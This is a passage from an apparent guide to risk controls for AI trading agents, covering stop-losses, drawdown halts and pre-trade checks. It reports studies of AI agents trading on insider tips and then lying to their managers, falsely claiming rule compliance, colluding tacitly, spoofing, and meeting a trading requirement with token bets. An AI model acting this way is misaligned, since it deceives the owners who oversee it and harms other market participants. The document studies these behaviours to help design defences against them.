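An abrupt halt lets the agent bet normally until its capital falls to the limit, so the last bet can take it well below. For example, an agent starts with $10,000, stakes 10% of its capital on each bet and must halt at $8,000. If it loses its first three bets, its capital falls to $9,000, $8,100 and then $7,290, so it halts $710 below the limit.

*On Control of Drawdown* (Hsieh, 2026) proves that a drawdown limit is certain to hold if and only if the largest possible loss on the next trade, including costs, never exceeds the *cushion*, the amount by which the bankroll exceeds the floor. With a bankroll of $8,100 and a floor of $8,000, the cushion is $100, so the agent may stake at most $100. The owner can add this rule to an ordinary halt by having the software reduce any stake that exceeds the cushion. The guarantee depends on knowing the largest possible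 loss, which is the stake plus any fee for a contract paid in full but may be unknown for a leveraged position.

Another approach reduces the stake well before the floor. *Constant proportion portfolio insurance* invests a fixed multiple of the cushion. Browne and Kosowski, in *Drawdown Minimization*, write the rule as

*x* = *k*(*W* − *F*),

where *x* is the amount invested, *W* the bankroll, *F* the floor and *k* the multiple. With a floor of $8,000, the agent in the running example has a cushion of $2,000 and in effect treats it as its whole bankroll. The Kelly stake is then 10% of the cushion, or $200. If the agent still staked $1,000, it would be risking half its cushion on each bet. That is five times Kelly, and the cushion would soon shrink to almost nothing.

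*Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns* (Grossman and Zhou, 1993) studies a floor that rises with the investor's peak wealth. For a broad class of investors who want to lose no more than a fixed percentage of that peak, the best amount to invest is again proportional to the cushion. The table compares these rules on one account that rises and then falls.

| Bankroll | 5% stake, halt at $8,000 | 10% of cushion above $8,000 | 10% of cushion above 80% of peak |
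|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 at the start | $500 | $200 | $200 |
| $12,000, a new peak | $600 | $400 | $240 |
| Back to $10,000 | $500 | $200 | $40 |
| Down to $9,700 | $485 | $170 | $10 |

With the rising floor, an agent that has returned to its starting balance can bet very little. It has kept most of what the owner wanted to protect, but would need a long run of wins to recover.

The fixed floor slows growth at first. After 55 wins in 100 bets, the agent staking 10% of its cushion would have about $11,300. An agent staking a constant 2% of its bankroll, also $200 at the start, would have about $11,970, but with a 13% chance of ever falling to $8,000. Over 1,000 bets with 550 wins, the cushion rule would produce about $307,000 and the constant 2% stake about $60,000, because the floor becomes a tiny share of the bankroll as it grows. By then the agent is staking nearly full Kelly, so an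 owner who wants to protect those gains has to raise the floor.

Browne and Kosowski note that the floor is safe when prices move continuously, but real bets settle in jumps. *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* (2005) shows that the rising-floor rule no longer guarantees the fastest long-run growth when investors can act only at intervals. Hsieh calculates the best policy for a limited number of independent bets and shows that its expected return is never lower than that of staking a fixed percentage under the same guaranteed limit. For 20 bets and a 20% limit, that fixed percentage could be at most 1.1%, since the agent might lose all 20. But Hsieh's policy maximises expected wealth, so the agent in the running example would stake its entire cushion on the last bet.

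An agent needs a halt rule even if it shrinks its stakes as it loses. Without an edge, it would keep making ever smaller losing bets until it had lost almost all of the $2,000.

### When a stop-loss on one position helps

A *stop-loss* sells a position once its price falls to a set level. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, measure its value by comparing a strategy's average return with and without the rule. The two differ only while the stop keeps the investor out of the market, so the benefit is

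*p* × (return on cash − strategy's average return while stopped out),

where *p* is the share of time spent out of the market.

If returns follow a random walk, past losses don't help predict future returns. A stop then always lowers the average return of a strategy that beats cash. For example, if a strategy earns six percentage points a year more than cash, and stops keep it in cash 20% of the time, they reduce its average return by 1.2 points a year. The stop may still reduce volatility, but a smaller stake would do that too.

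Stops do more harm when prices tend to bounce back, because the investor sells before the recovery. They can help when losses tend to continue. In Kaminski and Lo's simple model of such trends, a stop with reasonable settings raises the average return if the correlation between one period's return and the next is at least as large as the strategy's Sharpe ratio for that period. A better strategy therefore needs a stronger trend to justify a stop. For a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, the monthly correlation would have to be about 0.29, which is high.

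They also consider markets that switch between good and bad periods. Suppose a strategy gains 1% in a good month and loses 2% in a bad one, while cash earns nothing. A stop raises the average return if more than a third of the months it avoids are bad.

Kaminski and Lo tested stop-loss rules on American stock-index futures from 1993 to 2011, moving the money into Treasury-note futures after a loss. Rules based on short periods generally reduced returns, but some based on a month or longer increased them, in one case by 1.5 percentage points, with volatility five points lower. Part of the gain came from bonds doing well after stocks fell, so an agent that moves into cash may not gain as much. LeCompte's *Stop-losses on Stock Positions in Depth* summarises a 2015 paper that found a similar pattern in individual American stocks from 1964 to 2014. Tight daily stops did worse than holding the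 stocks, because of trading costs and price reversals, while wide ten-day stops did about as well after adjusting for risk.

On a prediction market, a stop-loss can contradict the agent's own forecast. Suppose the agent buys contracts at 50 cents and the price falls to 40. If it still believes the contracts have a 0.55 probability of paying out, its expected return has risen from 10% to 37.5%, and it has no reason to sell. If the market price is right, selling brings no average gain and incurs fees. But the fall may reflect news that the agent has missed, so it should trigger a new forecast and block further purchases until that forecast is ready.

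### Stops in trading agents

In *Optimal Stop-Loss and Take-Profit Parameterization for Autonomous Trading Agent Swarm*, Li, Laryea and Ihlamur (2026) replayed more than 900 past cryptocurrency trades by a group of about 10 to 20 agents. They kept the purchases the same and tried 8,960 combinations of selling rules. The existing system sold after a 25% loss and had a Sharpe ratio of 0.419. The best combination sold after a 10% loss, took profits earlier and had a ratio of 0.525. The ratio rose to 0.653 when the researchers based the stop-loss level on each asset's recent price range and cut stakes to a quarter after two straight losses.

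These gains are weak evidence for a 10% stop. With so many combinations, some would look good by luck. Li and colleagues first planned to choose the rules on older trades and test them on newer ones, but the newer trades came from the start of the Iran war, and some test Sharpe ratios were as low as −5. They then shuffled the trades so that the selection and test samples both included trades from before and during the crisis. They acknowledge that this effectively fits the result to the data. Owners most need stops to work in a sudden crisis, and the original test suggests that the tuned rules didn't prevent heavy losses. The rule that cuts stakes after two straight losses would also often trigger by chance, because even a sound agent in the running example has two losses in a row after only about seven bets on average.

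An agent can follow its stops closely and still lose money. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) examined 2,627 positions taken by four agents that their company, Hygentra, runs. By value, 97.5% of losses fell within the stops the agents declared when they opened the positions. Only 1.5% of losing trades lost more than one and a half times the declared amount. But one agent lost an average of 0.043% per trade. Even if every stop had worked perfectly, it would have lost 0.023% per trade, because it didn't win often enough.

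A configuration change also switched off the stops and profit targets from 13 to 25 August 2026, during a sharp rise in the market. Another agent's small overall profit came entirely from trades that its rules didn't close, most of them during that outage. The stops could have sold some of those positions too early, but without them the agents had no protection if the market had fallen sharply instead.

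### Price gaps and selling at the bottom

In Naja and colleagues' study, 82% of the trades were simulated, and real stops can perform worse because they don't guarantee a price. Suppose the agent puts a stop at 40 cents on its 2,000 contracts, expecting to lose at most $200 of the $1,000 it paid. If news breaks and the next buyer offers 5 cents, it loses $900. Contracts on events are especially prone to such price gaps because a single announcement can decide the result. The agent could refuse to sell below 38 cents, but then it might not sell at all. A cap on the stake limits the loss in either case, so the owner should set the cap as if the stop didn't exist.

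Stops and halts can also sell just before prices recover, as AdvisorAnalyst's *Stop the Losses* (2025) warns. A 20% drawdown halt checked at the end of each month would have closed Capital Decimation Partners, Lo's imaginary put-selling fund, in September 1998, and missed its 27% gain in October. The halt would still have been sensible for an owner who had just discovered how much the fund could lose, but the missed gain shows why a halt shouldn't automatically sell everything, especially positions whose remaining loss is limited.

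### Daily limits that reset

A daily loss limit catches sudden faults, such as a broken price feed, but does little against steady losses because it resets each day. If the limit is 3% and the agent loses exactly that much every day, a $10,000 account falls below $8,000 on the eighth day and loses 46% of its value in 20 days without breaking the rule. The owner therefore also needs a drawdown halt that doesn't reset.

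A 3% daily loss limit is safer if it applies to a rolling 24-hour period. If the count restarts at midnight, the agent can lose 3% just before midnight and another 3% just after. The limit should also include falls in the value of open positions, or the agent can stay within it by never selling its losing positions.

A daily limit can stop a sound agent as easily as a drawdown halt can. If the agent in the running example has correct probabilities and stakes 2.7% on each of ten consecutive bets a day, a 3% limit will stop it on about 44% of days and a 10% limit on about 15%. An owner who wants only to catch faults should choose a limit that losses from ordinary bad luck rarely reach.

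### Stopping when the edge seems gone

It takes a long time to tell from an agent's balance whether it has an edge, especially if its stakes are small. With 50-cent contracts, an agent that wins 55% of the time needs about 400 bets before its win rate is two standard errors above 50%.

An efficient way to use the evidence is to keep a second bankroll on paper that always bets full Kelly on the agent's forecasts, whatever the real account stakes. Over time it grows only if the forecasts are more accurate than the market's prices. Trading can halt if the paper bankroll falls to a tenth of its starting value, which has at most a 10% chance of ever happening if the agent's probabilities are right. If the 50-cent contracts really pay half the time, the paper bankroll takes about 470 bets on average to fall that far. A real account staking 2.5% per bet would typically have lost about 14% by then,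 so this halt would usually come before the one at $8,000.

An owner can cut the stakes before stopping the agent altogether. Grady and colleagues report that one Claude Opus 4.6 run in the football simulation reduced its stakes from 0.25 to 0.15 of Kelly after a series of drawdowns. Smaller stakes help only if the agent has a real edge but has overestimated it.

### Restarting after a halt

A drawdown halt, which stops trading once losses reach a set limit, gives little protection if the agent can lift it. After losing money, the agent may still rely on the forecasts that caused the loss, and language models told to pursue a goal often keep gambling after losses. The owner should restart trading only after checking whether the losses came from bad luck, bad forecasts or a software fault.

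Restarting also gives the agent a new loss allowance if the owner measures the next 20% from the reduced balance. Starting from $10,000, the first halt comes at $8,000, the second at $6,400 and the third at $5,120, so almost half the money is gone after three halts. To prevent this, the owner can set a floor at the beginning, such as $7,000, at which trading stops permanently, and require smaller stakes after each restart.

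While the agent is halted, it can keep making forecasts and recording the bets it would have placed. The stop in Kaminski and Lo's model similarly keeps tracking the abandoned strategy, and returns to it after a single period with a good enough return. One such period is too little evidence for restarting an agent whose edge is in doubt. The hypothetical bankroll from the recorded bets should first grow over several hundred bets, though this may take months.

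### Letting the agent do nothing

An agent also needs permission to stop for a day even when no rule requires it. When every price seems fair or too high, the best stake is zero, so an instruction to trade every day conflicts with almost any sensible objective.

Grady and colleagues required a bet on every matchday so that the models would work on their forecasts instead of abstaining. In the run where GPT-5.4 found no edge, it met this requirement by making penny bets. With a minimum bet of £5, an agent with no edge would have lost about £32 over the 120 matchdays to the bookmakers' margin alone, or 14% of its £220.

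Token bets also make the record misleading, because an agent that has effectively stopped trading still looks active. To check that the agent is working, an owner can ask for a forecast and a reason each day, even when it doesn't trade. The owner can then also tell whether the agent decided to wait or the program crashed.

Of the four Hygentra agents, the most profitable per trade closed 178 positions in six and a half months, and none in April, while the one that lost money overall closed 1,507. Four agents are too few to show that trading less caused the better results. But all four lost money when the market was rising with low volatility, which was when they made 27% of their trades. An agent that had recognised these conditions in time could have improved its results by waiting.

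## Rules of conduct that a profit goal leaves out

Caps and stop-trading rules protect the owner's money, but an agent can obey all of them and still cheat other traders or break the law. A profit objective gives a dollar from misconduct the same value as a dollar from a good forecast, and misconduct is often the easier way to earn it.

Suppose the agent in the running example is about to buy 2,000 contracts at 50 cents, for an expected profit of $100. If it finds a confidential email showing that the event is certain to happen, its expected profit rises to $1,000. Without the email, it could still raise its expected profit by *spoofing*, which means posting offers it plans to cancel in order to move the price. If it offers to sell 4,000 contracts at 51 cents, and other traders see heavy selling and lower their prices, it can buy at 48 cents for an expected profit of $140. An exposure cap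 limits the size of the false offer but doesn't forbid it.

A profit goal can also reward two less obvious kinds of misconduct, collusion and false reporting. Agents that all know a contract is cheap can each buy less, which keeps the price low for all of them. And if an honest report would lead the owner to reverse a trade, an agent can protect the profit by filing a false one.

### The insider-trading experiment

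In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn tested whether a language model would trade on inside information and then hide it. GPT-4 played an investment manager at a simulated company that pressed it for better results. It received a tip about an unannounced merger and later had to report its trades to its manager, and its instructions did not tell it to lie.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) recounts how GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and left the tip out of its report. Its instructions ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging insider trading. Changing them substantially changed how often it made the trade, even though the pressure and the opportunity stayed the same.

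*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reran the scenario on seven openly available models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. It combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times per model. In some runs one agent did everything. In others, one agent gathered information, another recommended a trade, and a third made the decision and reported it.

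| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, if it traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception when questioned, if it hid the tip | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Agents that made the trade nearly always lied about it. In one run, the manager asked Llama-3.1-70B directly whether it had known about the merger. The model reasoned that it needed to "formulate a deceptive response", then attributed the trade to its algorithms and market trends.

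Ethical instructions worked much better on single agents than on teams. When agents had these instructions and the prompt described a threat to the organisation's survival, single agents traded on the tip and kept up the deception in about 9% of runs, while teams did so in 80%. The teams often shared a cover story. An owner who tests one agent but deploys a team could badly underestimate the risk.

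Training helped more reliably. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, and then adjusted each model's answers towards those of a smaller model with the same training. Sustained deception fell from 31% to 6% of runs for single agents and from 62% to 15% for teams. The models also made the insider trade less often. All seven models are newer than the original GPT-4 but weak by the standards of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to current trading agents.

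### Whether the false report was deliberate

Shkolnikov argues that a false report doesn't by itself show an intention to deceive. Suppose a program tossed one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit the trade. It would trade and deny it a quarter of the time, without intending anything.

To look for something closer to intent, Shkolnikov reran the reporting step on two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He asked each model whether non-public information had reached the agent before the announcement, and measured how strongly the model favoured a false answer before it answered. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager didn't already know about the tip than when the manager did. The chance of misleading someone therefore affected the answer, though the effect almost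 vanished in Qwen when the question was phrased negatively.

The models showed much more concealment when they were also told to attribute the trade to public analysis than when they were only told to protect the profit and warned that an honest report would mean losing it. The extra instruction raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so the experiment didn't show that the models had invented the strategy.

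A false report does an owner the same damage whatever caused it. Shkolnikov also found that when a model had picked an option at random, its later explanation justified that option. Asking an agent why it made a trade is therefore a poor way to find out, and a log of everything it had read before the order is better evidence.

### Telling newer models to follow the rules

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on ordinary market rules, such as limits on daily price moves and bans on short selling. Each model traded a simulated account of $100,000 for ten days, and every prompt included the rules. Some prompts asked for the best risk-adjusted returns within the rules. Others said "Your ONLY goal is maximum profit" and urged the model to push every boundary. The table gives the average share of orders that broke a market rule.

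| Model | Returns within the rules | Maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.2% | 13.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.6% | 12.3% |

The profit instruction may have done less harm than the first two rows suggest. Sessions without orders count as zero, and Astra placed no orders in half of its sessions under the milder instruction. When it did trade, about 14% of its orders broke a rule under the milder instruction and 16% under the profit instruction. The price paths also differed between the two instructions, and some breaches depended on account details that the prompts omitted.

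Agents still broke the rules many times when explicitly told to stay within them. In an earlier test, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that a stock had risen 15.4%, well beyond the 10% daily limit, but still tried to sell 900 shares at that price. It also wrote that the order complied with every rule, but the simulator's code rejected the order.

### Learning to collude without being told to

*Tacit collusion* means that competitors keep their profits above the competitive level without any agreement. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) shows that simple trading programs can learn to do this. In the paper's main simulations, two programs are given an asset's value. Other investors aren't, and some of them trade at random. Each program's only goal is to maximise its own profit, and the two can't communicate. They use Q-learning, a basic form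 of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how profitable each order size is in each situation. A program usually picks the size with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another.

To see why restraint is profitable, suppose the asset is worth $6 more than its price, and every 100 shares the programs buy raise the price by $1.

| Program A buys | Program B buys | A's profit | B's profit |
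|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | $400 | $400 |
| 150 | 150 | $450 | $450 |
| 225 | 150 | $506 | $338 |

If both compete, each buys 200 shares. Both do better if each buys only 150, but then either can gain by buying more, so something has to keep them at 150.

When there is little random trading and many investors ignore the asset's true value, the programs learn to punish each other. If the price moves much further than it would if both held back, they start trading aggressively, which reduces profits for both. Buying extra shares today then costs more in later rounds than it earns.

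When random trading is heavy, a program can infer little from a price move about what the other program did, so punishment doesn't work. The programs still trade less aggressively because of a flaw in how they learn. Large orders have the most variable results. If one loses heavily by chance, the program gives that order size a low profit estimate and stops using it, so it never corrects the estimate. If one does well by chance, the program keeps using that size until the estimate falls back to the true average. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect, and the programs gradually abandon large orders. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

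In 1,000 simulations of each setting, average profits were above the competitive level for every amount of random trading tested, and highest when random trading was either very light or very heavy. Other investors were worse off because prices reflected the asset's value less accurately and trading became harder.

The study is a proof of concept. Its programs all used the same algorithm and settings, and took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down. Learning can be faster, at least in a simpler problem. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two firms setting product prices and found that newer algorithms could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of the simulations, the algorithms had learned to punish a one-round price cut enough to make it unprofitable.

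In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. That is a fair question about blame, but the behaviour costs other investors the same whatever it is called. His objection also shows that a rule against collusive agreements wouldn't help, because these programs never make one.

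An agent with $10,000 is too small to move prices in a large market alone. Collusion is a greater concern when thousands of agents run on the same model, because Dou and colleagues find that similar algorithms make both kinds easier.

### Two language models with legitimate tasks

An agent can also break a conduct rule while doing an ordinary job. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, put Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 through 1,680 simulated trading sessions, each lasting 12 minutes with a decision every minute. They varied four things:

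- **Task:** buy 40 lots cheaply, or act as a *market maker*, which offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices.
- **Prompt:** the task alone, or the task with a one-sentence reminder about conduct.
- **Gate:** no check on orders beyond a basic position limit, a check on each order, or that check plus a cap on the total quantity of open orders on each side.
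- **Price response:** whether other traders' prices moved when open orders piled up on one side of the market.

A separate program checked for three spoofing patterns and for *self-matches*, in which the same account is both buyer and seller. Traders who do this deliberately, to make a market look busier than it is, are guilty of wash trading. A market maker can also do it by accident when its new order trades against one of its old ones.

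Neither model triggered an alert in the buying task. As market makers they triggered some, all for self-matches. The table compares sessions without a gate to sessions with the strictest gate. A model's completed trades are the smaller of the number of lots it bought and the number it sold.

| Model and prompt | Sessions with an alert, no gate | With gate | Completed trades, no gate | With gate |
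|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |

The gate removed every alert by rejecting any order that would trade with another order from the same account. The models still made the mistake, and the gate rejected 16 such orders from Sonnet. An owner judging an agent's behaviour should therefore count the orders the gate rejects as well as those it lets through.

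The gate reduced Sonnet's completed trades by about 15%, but preventing self-matches accounted for very little of that reduction. Of 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a rule against quoting at more than two prices on one side, and 9 exceeded the cap on total quantity. An owner could probably drop the rule on price levels and keep most of the benefit while losing fewer trades, though that rule is also meant to make spoofing harder. In the buying task, the cap on total quantity reduced the share of the order that Haiku completed by five percentage points.

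The reminder made Sonnet's alerts less frequent, with no clear loss of trades. Haiku rarely matched its own orders even without the reminder, and with it completed 2.8 fewer lots per session for no detectable benefit. The study tested two models and one wording, so it can't show which reminders work in general.

### Which rules a program can check

A program can enforce a conduct rule before a trade if the order, the account and the current price are enough to decide whether the order breaks the rule. Many important rules also depend on what the agent knew or why it acted.

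| Rule | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No trading with yourself | Whether the order would match one of the account's own | Almost nothing |
| Price limits and short-selling bans | The order, the price and the account's holdings | Almost nothing |
| No insider trading | Whether the asset is on a list of forbidden ones | Whether information is confidential and important enough to put the asset on the list |
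| No spoofing | Whether the agent cancels large orders just after trading on the other side | Whether it planned to cancel them from the start |
| No collusion | Whether agents exchange messages about their orders | Whether they are holding back out of caution or to keep profits high |
| Honest reports | Whether the stated trades and sources match the log | Whether an omission is misleading |

Spoofing is hard to identify because honest traders cancel orders too. If the agent offers contracts at 51 cents, buys some at 48 and then cancels the offer in response to news, its orders look the same as a spoofer's. Nandi and colleagues note that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, considers whether a trader intended to cancel the order before it could trade. A pattern of orders can justify an investigation but doesn't prove that intent.

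Language models are not yet reliable at identifying manipulative orders. Luo and colleagues tested four of them on simulated records covering five kinds of manipulation, including spoofing and wash trading. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of manipulative orders found with the share of alerts that were correct, ranged from 61% to 71%. A simple statistical model trained on 900 labelled examples scored 89%, though it had the advantage of training on the same kinds of manipulation.

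A trader's reasoning can also mislead the model that checks its orders. When Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed orders that broke the simulator's rules, it approved 6% of them without the trader's reasoning and 15% with it. Instructing the model to check each claim in the reasoning against the account's records reduced the 15% to 2%.

An owner can often avoid having to judge intent by setting a stricter rule. The agent in the running example only needs to buy contracts and wait for them to pay, so the owner could forbid it to buy in any market where it has an open offer to sell or has cancelled one in the past ten minutes. This would block the spoofing trade and barely limit this agent, although a market maker couldn't work under such a rule. To prevent trading on inside information, the owner can restrict what the agent reads. An agent that trades on public news doesn't need access to its owner's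 email.

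## Where limits are enforced: prompt, code or broker

A limit protects the owner only if something applies it to every order. A rule such as "never have more than $270 on one event" can sit in the agent's instructions, in the code that sizes its bets, in a separate program that checks each order, at the broker or at the exchange.

| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | How it usually fails |
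|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The owner | The model misreads the rule, miscalculates or doesn't follow it |
| The agent's sizing code | The owner, and the agent if it can edit the code | The agent doesn't run the code or gives it a bad probability |
| Separate pre-trade check | The owner alone, if the permissions are right | The program works from wrong account data or doesn't see every order |
| Broker | The broker, and the customer for some settings | The limit is too loose for this customer |
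| Exchange | The exchange | The limit protects the market, not the customer's bankroll |

### Instructions and the agent's own code

A *prompt limit* exists only in the agent's instructions, so it works only if the model follows it. Prompt limits are easy to write and can express rules that need judgement, such as "don't bet on a report you can't confirm". But models sometimes break even simple numerical rules, as they did in the tests by Luo and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues.

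Sizing code does the arithmetic reliably, but only if the agent runs it, which some models in the football simulation failed to do. The code also doesn't detect overconfident forecasts. If the agent can edit the code, a cap inside it is no more binding than one in the prompt.

### A separate check on every order

A *pre-trade check* is a test that a program applies to each order before it reaches the market. It is a hard limit only if every order must pass through the program and the agent has no permission to change the program or its settings. Zhang and colleagues used this design in Prediction Arena, their trading test for language models. The models could use only tools on an approved list, and a separate program validated each trade and sent it to the exchange.

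The program should get the cash balance, open positions and unfilled orders from the broker instead of relying on the agent's notes. If it can't get them, it should block every order that adds risk but still let the agent cancel orders. The program's limits shouldn't depend on the agent's forecasts.

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Raven-Agent has five limits outside the language model: a cap on each trade, a cap on each event, a cap on total exposure, a stop-loss on each position and a halt after a large drawdown. The program also rejects orders based on old market data and orders for contracts that aren't on an approved list. It records a reason for each rejection, so the owner can see what the agent tried to do.

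The owner should still put the limits in the instructions. An agent whose instructions include a $270 cap can plan within it instead of repeatedly proposing orders that the program will reject.

### One order, step by step

Suppose the agent in the running example has a bankroll of $10,000, made up of $2,700 in open positions, $100 set aside for an unfilled order and $7,200 in free cash. The owner has given the pre-trade program four rules:

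- Pay no more than two cents above the last traded price.
- Stake at most $270 on any one event.
- Keep total exposure, including unfilled orders, at or below $3,000.
- Make no new bets once the bankroll has fallen to $8,000.

The agent finds a contract that last traded at 50 cents and gives it a 0.55 probability of paying out. The full Kelly stake is $1,000, and the agent is instructed to bet a quarter of that. The sizing code correctly returns $250, which buys 500 contracts. But when the model writes the order, it adds a zero and requests 5,000 contracts, which cost $2,500.

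| Check | Limit | 5,000 contracts | 500 contracts | 400 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 52 cents | 50 cents, pass | 50 cents, pass | 50 cents, pass |
| Bankroll | Above $8,000 | $10,000, pass | $10,000, pass | $10,000, pass |
| Stake on this event | $270 | $2,500, **fail** | $250, pass | $200, pass |
| Total exposure | $3,000 | $5,300, **fail** | $3,050, **fail** | $3,000, pass |
| Free cash, checked by the broker | $7,200 | $2,500, would pass | $250, would pass | $200, pass |

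The program rejects the order for 5,000 contracts and returns the reason to the agent. The agent corrects the number to 500, but that would take its total exposure $50 over the limit, so it tries again with 400. This order passes, and the broker confirms that the account can pay for it. Only 300 contracts are on sale at the exchange at 50 cents, so the agent buys those for $150, and its order for the other 100 stays open. The program counts the remaining $50 as exposure until the order fills or the agent cancels it. Raven-Agent avoids such leftovers by using orders that the exchange must either fill completely at once or cancel.

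The broker's cash check would have allowed the mistaken order, because the account had enough money to pay for it. If the bet had lost, the bankroll would have dropped to $7,500, well below the level at which the owner wanted trading to stop.

The program could instead have trimmed the first order to fit the limits, producing the same 400 contracts in one step. But an order ten times too large suggests a fault, and trimming it would let a faulty agent keep trading. An owner could trim orders that are slightly over a limit, but reject any that are more than twice the limit and send an alert.

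### Six models trading real money under a cap

In Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an American prediction market, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. Their prompt told them to maximise profit, to trade only when they expected a gain, and to size positions according to conviction, timing, risk and available capital. Code limited each model to 15% of its account in any one market, measured by what it had paid for its positions, and blocked any trade it couldn't afford after fees. The models couldn't borrow or add money.

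| Model | Return over 57 days | Largest drawdown | Share of settled positions that made money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 16.3% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | −20.0% | 30.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 18.4% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 25.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 30.8% | 15.4% |

No model went bust, but every model lost a substantial part of its money through trades that the cap allowed. The largest loss on a single settled position was $928, well below the $1,500 that the cap permitted at the start. The cap also applied to each market separately. Grok 4.20 lost on several related positions when they settled on 11 February, and its account fell by 9% in under six hours. Zhang and colleagues plan to add checks for correlated positions.

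These results don't show how much the cap helped, because no model traded without it. They also come mostly from weather markets, which accounted for 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions. With the same cap on Polymarket, another prediction market, the same models lost only 1.1% on average over four weeks.

Zhang and colleagues worry that the 15% cap hides differences in forecasting skill. In their example, a model correctly gives an event a 90% chance when the contract costs 60 cents. The full Kelly stake is 75% of the bankroll and quarter Kelly is almost 19%, so the cap reduces both to 15%. A model that gave the event only a 66% chance would also stake 15% at full Kelly, so the two models would make the same profit although their forecasts differ greatly. Zhang and colleagues describe the cap as a compromise between letting good forecasters bet more and preventing one trade from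 ruining a model.

This is a bigger problem for a benchmark than for an owner, who can measure an agent's skill from its recorded forecasts without letting it bet more. All six models lost money, so larger stakes on the same forecasts would probably have lost more.

*Beyond Forecasting* cites Prediction Arena as evidence that models frequently ignore risk guidance in prompts, but Zhang and colleagues report no test of whether the models followed that guidance. Testing this would also require a more exact instruction, because it is hard to tell when a model has disobeyed advice to consider its conviction and available capital.

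### Replaying the same forecasts under different rules

*Beyond Forecasting* replayed Raven-Agent's past decisions to compare five sets of trading rules on the same forecasts. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the return.

| Rule | Bets | Total staked | Return on money staked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every bet with a believed advantage | 58 | $580 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
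| Same bets, with stakes proportional to the advantage | 58 | $580 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 on bets with an advantage above five percentage points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on bets that pass Raven-Agent's filters and limits | 42 | $420 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Quarter Kelly on those 42 bets | 42 | $820 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The positive result comes from only 42 bets. Its interval comes from resampling individual trades as if they were independent, but Raven-Agent often made several bets on the same theory, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. A replay that added 90 trades from an earlier archive returned 5.9% with flat $10 stakes (interval −4.5% to +16.1%).

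The last two rows use the same bets, so the difference between them comes from the stakes. The effect of the hard limits is unclear because the filters for old data, low confidence and thin markets changed at the same time. The replay also held every position until it settled or until a fixed valuation date, so it didn't test the stop-loss. Code applied all five sets of rules, so the replay didn't compare prompt limits with hard limits. That comparison would require giving a model the same limits in its instructions and letting it place the orders.

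The case for putting limits in code therefore rests less on this replay than on the fact that a hard limit blocks an oversized order regardless of the model's reasoning. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* reports that 10 of the 22 options-trading systems that could place orders enforced a pre-trade limit outside the model.

### Knight Capital's limits

A limit in a firm's software can still fail if it isn't connected to the orders. In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how the firm lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012.

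Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July it installed new router code on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once activated this function, so orders with that setting started it again on the eighth server.

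The old function was supposed to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed shares and hadn't retested the function, so the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions.

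Knight had a $2 million cap on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but it hadn't linked the cap to the software that sent orders. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. The tool raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing while the software kept sending orders.

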